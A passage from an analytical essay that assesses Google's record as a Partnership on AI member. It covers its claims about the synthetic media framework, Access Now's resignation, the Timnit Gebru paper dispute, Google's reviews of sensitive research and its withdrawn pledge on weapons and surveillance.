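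Joining the framework is reasonable evidence for the first, since supporters agree to take part in a community that shares what it learns, but weak evidence for the second, which calls for working technology. Google did not need the framework to make its case there, because it had other measures to report, including a test version of its SynthID watermark and a rule that election advertisers must disclose altered material. Google had also joined a week before the White House announcement, so it was counting something it had already done as progress on a new promise.

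Google was more careful when the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked companies how they were meeting the same commitments. In its January 2025 reply, Google cited its contribution to the Partnership's guidance on releasing large AI models, again under information sharing. For labelling AI content, it cited SynthID, its work on technical standards and its rules for advertisers and YouTube creators, but not the framework. Amazon also cited the Partnership in its reply.

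In April 2025 Google reported to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, on how it was following the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In that report, Google (2025) wrote that it, the Partnership and other organisations had "jointly launched" frameworks on safe deployment, synthetic media and data enrichment. This is wrong, or at best exaggerated, for the synthetic media framework. Google may have contributed to earlier discussions, but it joined that framework as a supporter five months after the launch.

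In answer to another question on the same form, Google said it provided information about the sourcing of its data annotation and enrichment. It pointed to its model cards and technical reports but did not mention wages or suppliers. The GlobalLogic workers published their demands that same month, and the form would have been a good place to state whether the living wage rule applied to them.

Citing membership this way uses one voluntary promise as evidence for another. A government official who followed the reference from the White House commitments to the framework would read that the Partnership does not audit its supporters.

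### How far to trust the participants' own accounts

These case studies come from organizations that helped create what they describe. The Partnership designed DeepMind's procedure with DeepMind and then wrote the case study, in which Jindal thanks Paterson and Hawkins, who wrote DeepMind's announcement, for their leadership. Google wrote about its own labelling policy. The case studies are still good evidence of what the rules were and how the companies explained them. They are most believable where they report problems, such as the trouble with platforms that hide workers' locations, which Jindal had no obvious reason to invent.

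Participants also choose what to write about. Google could have described a harmful fake that its systems missed and what it did next, but it chose a design question on which it had a view to promote. Code for Africa, a civil society group whose case appeared in the same round, analysed an AI-generated video of a burning South African flag that a political party released without a label before the 2024 election. Outsiders can look up that video and dispute the analysis. It was easier for Code for Africa to be frank, though, because it was writing about someone else's mistake.

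Even without an auditor, DeepMind could have made its case much easier to check by publishing how many projects its reviewers sent back, what it paid in each country and what workers said when asked.

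## What departing members and Google's own conduct show

Much of the Partnership's work happens in private meetings, so people who attended and later complained are useful sources. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member and published its reasons.

### Access Now's resignation

When Access Now announced it was joining the Partnership, it called ethical principles only a first step and said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It also wanted governments to adopt binding safeguards.

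In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had learned from talking with other members but that civil society's role was shrinking. It said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that the Partnership had encouraged them to consult civil society groups systematically.

The two sides also disagreed about facial recognition. Access Now wanted to ban it and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership had produced an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat (2020). Its members were unlikely to agree on a position, because the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology.

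Access Now named no company in the letter, so its criticism applies to Google only as one of more than 100 members. Access Now might also have missed changes that companies made internally. But it was the kind of group that companies were supposed to consult, so it was in a good position to judge whether they did.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

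None of her named examples involved Google, but DeepMind adopted its data enrichment rules two years later, which somewhat supports her request for patience.

### An insider's account from MIT

Rodrigo Ochigame made a harsher criticism in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), arguing that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on their products. Ochigame had been a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership.

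The main example was a California bail law that expanded the use of risk assessment tools, software that scores defendants to help courts decide whom to hold before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to the state's Judicial Council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and several colleagues opposed the tools altogether. They thought the draft statement treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix, and that the nonprofits' names made the companies' position look respectable.

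They urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to quit the Partnership. He kept the lab in it but complained in an email to a hedge fund manager that "they water down stuff we try to say".

Ochigame also writes that Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, met in January 2019 and discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", and that both men said their original intentions had been better. If this is accurate, Suleyman had serious doubts little more than two years after he promised accountability on DeepMind's behalf. But Ochigame is the only source for what Suleyman said, and Ito wrote the surviving message that mentions whitewashing. Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

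Lyons had already told Congress in 2018 that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation, and Ochigame accepted that its work may not have met the legal definition of lobbying. After members criticised the draft, staff added that many experts thought courts should never detain someone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this concession weak, and easy to make because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools.

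The Partnership later opposed using algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, and in 2020 it published a paper arguing that nobody should use PATTERN, a risk tool for federal prisoners. So critics inside the Partnership sometimes won. Still, it opposed tools that its largest members did not sell and stayed neutral on facial recognition, a market in which Google and the other founders all operated. Two topics are too few to prove that commercial interests explain the difference, and Lyons gave another reason for the neutrality.

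### Timnit Gebru's paper

The third tenet commits members to "open research and dialogue" about AI's effects on society, including its legal implications. In late 2020 Google blocked a paper on those effects by some of its researchers.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had written it with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several others. The paper was about large language models, systems that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), it covered four risks:

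- Training the models uses a great deal of energy, and the resulting climate damage falls hardest on poor communities.
- The training data is too large for anyone to check properly for racist or sexist material.
- Work on these models draws effort away from other kinds of AI research.
- The models write so fluently that people can use them to deceive others.

Google had a commercial interest in the subject, since one of these models, BERT, helped to run its search engine.

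Gebru and Google give different accounts of the review in emails reprinted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. By her account, managers then called her to a meeting at short notice and ordered her to retract the paper. They later offered to have her manager read her the criticisms from a confidential document, without revealing who had written them.

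Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and had submitted the paper to a conference without waiting for comments. The reviewers then concluded that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked Google to identify everyone consulted in the review and said that if it did not, she would agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her and had cut off her email before she could return from holiday to discuss a date.

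Critics doubted Dean's explanation. The paper had 128 references, and the draft that MIT Technology Review saw did mention work on reducing costs and measuring bias, though it argued that this was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, "never for the quality of the literature review". More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. The letter asked managers to explain why they had "unilaterally rejected" the paper, Allyn (2020) reported for NPR. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff that he would look into Gebru's departure, according to Jercich's *Google CEO weighs in on AI ethicist's controversial departure*.

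What happened to the paper matters more for the tenet than whether Gebru resigned. Any company that publishes research may reject a weak paper, and Dean said Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That record is enough to satisfy the tenet's loose commitment to open research. Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with the promise of dialogue, because the authors could not question their reviewers or learn the reviewers' identities. This went against the spirit of the tenet, but the wording is too loose to establish a breach.

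### Reviews of other papers

Google's treatment of other papers is stronger evidence of a breach. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters story, Google introduced an extra review that year that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as race, political affiliation and bias in its own services.

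A draft paper on content recommendation systems raised concerns that they could promote disinformation and unfair results. A manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version stated instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

Another team found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the team's draft explained how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, and that the team removed the discussion of those legal risks after the company's reviews.

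Google's lawyers had an obvious reason to object, because someone suing the company could have quoted the passage. But the tenet mentions AI's legal implications, so if Reuters' source was right, this comes closer to a breach than the decision on Gebru's paper, although it attracted much less attention. Google declined to comment on the story, and Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the same review.

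In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru and had told Reuters that the company risked censoring research. According to Fortune (2021), Google said she had violated its code of conduct and security policies.

DeepMind later introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report recounted in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Delaying a paper on a valuable technique does not conflict with the third tenet, which concerns AI's effects on society. But the Financial Times also reported that researchers found it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in products, and some of that work could fall under the tenet.

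### The Partnership's silence on Gebru

The Partnership does not appear to have commented publicly on Gebru's departure. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, about Lyons leaving as director in January 2021, Lyons and Horvitz praised the Partnership's research on diversity in the AI industry and its work on responsible publication. They mentioned neither Gebru nor Google.

Other organisations with ties to Google did respond. Times Higher Education reported that a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing suspended the company as a sponsor. In May 2021 three groups of researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), condemned both dismissals and questioned whether to keep Google Research as a sponsor.

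The Partnership had reason to be more cautious, since it needs companies to keep attending its meetings and had never promised to judge them. As a forum, it could still have invited Google and its critics to discuss how companies should review research on their own products, without taking a side on Gebru's employment.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its own AI principles in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

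Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had since produced common standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security", but did not mention weapons or surveillance.

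The new principles still set some limits. Google says it will stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and will assess whether the benefits of a project substantially outweigh the risks. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, accused Google of breaking its promise and replacing it with vague language.

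The accusation is fair with respect to Google's own promise, but removing the list did not breach the Partnership's human rights clause. Members agree to oppose the "development and use" of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, and removing a list from a web page is neither development nor use. Google's new wording is also close to that of the clause.

The clause covers only some automated weapons and surveillance, although a reporter for The Verge thought it seemed to cover both when the tenets first appeared. International law permits many weapons, so software that guides a missile towards enemy soldiers in a lawful attack would not necessarily violate any convention, even though Google's 2018 list would have ruled it out. The tenet also calls for members to promote technologies that "do no harm", but a company can promote those and still build others.

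Google's pledge was therefore much closer to a concrete obligation than the tenet, because it described what the company would not build in terms that an outsider could apply to a contract. But nobody outside Google could enforce the pledge, and Google could withdraw it at any time. The tenet belongs to the Partnership, so Google could not have deleted it in the same way, but Google had no need to because the tenet did not rule out lawful weapons.

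The Partnership did not include the change in the ten-year timeline it published in 2026. Its entries for 2025 cover international summits, AI agents and the European Union's code of practice. Google still cited the Partnership in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month that Google dropped the list, as one of the groups with which it had "partnered on AI responsibility".

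### Plans to check whether members keep their word

When the Partnership on AI announced its plans for its second decade, it wrote that responsible AI requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". The plans include a public tracker called the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report on results called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. A working group that includes people from outside the Partnership will guide the report's methods.

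As of early December 2026, the tracker was not yet open to the public and no edition of the annual report appeared to be out. The Partnership on AI named BBC StoryWorks and the think tank New America among the tracker's early contributors. It did not name Google, which may still join. The Partnership also plans to track international governance commitments, which could include the G7 code of conduct that Google already reports on.

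If companies choose what to enter, Google could report its watermarking research and leave out its weapons policy. The annual report will be more useful if its researchers also look for what companies have omitted.

The Partnership has already shown that it can do this. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how well 13 AI developers documented the effects of their models. It found moderate progress among the leading companies on reporting incidents and policy violations, and limited progress among the rest. Developers had published no research on risks related to "worker abuse and labor sourcing", the subject of DeepMind's rules. But the Partnership's summary gives results for groups of developers, not for each company, so it does not help anyone hold Google to a particular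 promise.

### Google without the Partnership

Nobody can observe how Google would have acted if it had never joined. A similar company that stayed out would be a useful comparison, but Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were all members. Baidu left early, but it operates under a different government and in a different market, so its later conduct would be weak evidence of how Google would have acted outside the partnership.

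Google's history does not settle the matter either. It was a member when it promised not to build AI weapons and when it withdrew that promise. The public explanation for the promise was the outcry over Project Maven, and for the withdrawal seven years later it was international competition. Discussions at the Partnership may have influenced the promise or delayed its withdrawal, but neither Google nor the Partnership has said so.

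Some influence would leave no public trace. For example, a Google researcher might hear an objection at a workshop and drop a feature before anyone outside the company knew it existed. The Partnership's confidentiality rules would make such conversations easier, but would also make it harder to prove that they took place.

Membership could also have done harm. Ochigame's argument implies that respected nonprofits made voluntary promises look adequate and so weakened the case for laws. Testing that would require knowing whether lawmakers would have acted sooner without the Partnership.
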